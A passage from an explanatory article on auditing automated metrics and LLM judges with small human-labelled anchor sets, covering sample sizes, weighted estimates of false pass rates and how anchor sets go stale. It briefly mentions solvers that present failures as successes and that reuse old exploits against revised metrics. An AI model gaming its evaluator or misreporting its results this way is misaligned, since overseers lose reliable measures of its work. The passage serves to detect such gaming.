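| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepting suggested code | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.15 would mean the metric ordered about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. So 80 labels are enough to get most of this method's benefit, but the resulting metric may still be poor. The developer also needs separate labels to audit it.

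With few labels, having more metrics to choose from can hurt. On a travel-planning task with 37 training examples, AutoMetrics reached a τ of 0.43 on validation data using only criteria written for the task, but 0.33 when it could also choose from the bank. Some of the bank's metrics had apparently matched the ratings by chance, as some candidates did on the ten-item anchor set. AutoMetrics therefore leaves out the bank by default when there are fewer than 80 examples.

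Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than new tasks do. Ryan and colleagues collected 200 runs of an airline customer-service agent, but these were eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Two of the five selected metrics had negative weights, meaning that better runs scored lower on them, and the system removed both. An agent optimised with the remaining three solved 72% of the test tasks, compared with 68% when optimised with the benchmark's own reward and 60% before optimisation. There were only 25 test tasks, so the difference between 72% and 68% is one task.

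### Which outputs should people label?

Bad outputs that look good are the most valuable items in an anchor set, because even a lenient metric may reject an obvious failure. They can be found among the outputs that the current metric passes, especially failures that the solver presents as successes. However, a set of only hard cases will make the metric look worse than it is on ordinary outputs. Such a set is useful for comparing two metrics, but not for estimating the overall false pass rate.

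Labelling outputs on which two candidate metrics give different results is also informative, because a label can't show which metric is better when both give the same result. But labelling only these outputs would miss the errors that both metrics share.

A developer can label samples of both disputed and undisputed reports, then weight the results by group size. Suppose the metric passes 1,000 reports and a second judge rejects 100 of them. People label 50 reports from each group and find 25 bad ones among the disputed reports and two among the undisputed ones.

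| Group | Reports | Labelled | Bad among the labelled | Estimated bad in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Both judges accept | 900 | 50 | 2 | 36 |

The estimate is 86 bad reports in 1,000, or 8.6%. Ignoring the weights would give 27%, about three times as high. Over 40% of the estimated bad reports are ones both judges accepted, although that part of the estimate is rough because it rests on two reports. To calculate the false pass rate, the developer would also have to label some reports that the metric rejected.

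Using a model to label more examples is a poor way to enlarge the set. For the code-quality judge described earlier, Wahi calibrated the labelling model against only 15 human scores. Even if such a model matched all 15, its error rate could still be as high as 18% by the upper-limit formula. If the labelling model and the judge made the same error, that would also count as agreement.

### How anchors age

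An anchor set reflects the solver that produced its outputs. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on one generation of models' responses. Most had difficulty with newer models' responses and less trouble with older models' responses. All the judges also did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated responses require stronger judges. A loop that updates both its tasks and its solver therefore makes its anchor set outdated in two ways, because both the questions and the responses change.

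Replacing the judge requires less new labelling than replacing the solver. A developer can run a new judge on the old labelled outputs and measure its error rates without new labels. The metric may need refitting, though, because Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model did worse when another model applied them. A new solver produces new outputs, and the developer needs new labels to measure the judge's error rates on them.

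After each substantial change to the solver, the developer should label a fresh random sample of its outputs and use it for only one audit. After that, those items can join the training anchor. The older items are worth keeping because a revised metric may accept faults that the previous version rejected, and the solver can start using an old exploit again.

These audits need more labels as the solver improves. When 10% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 bad ones. When only 3% are bad, it takes about 1,000 labels to find as many. A developer who can't collect that many has to accept a looser limit on the false pass rate, or deliberately search for bad outputs and weight the results to account for this.
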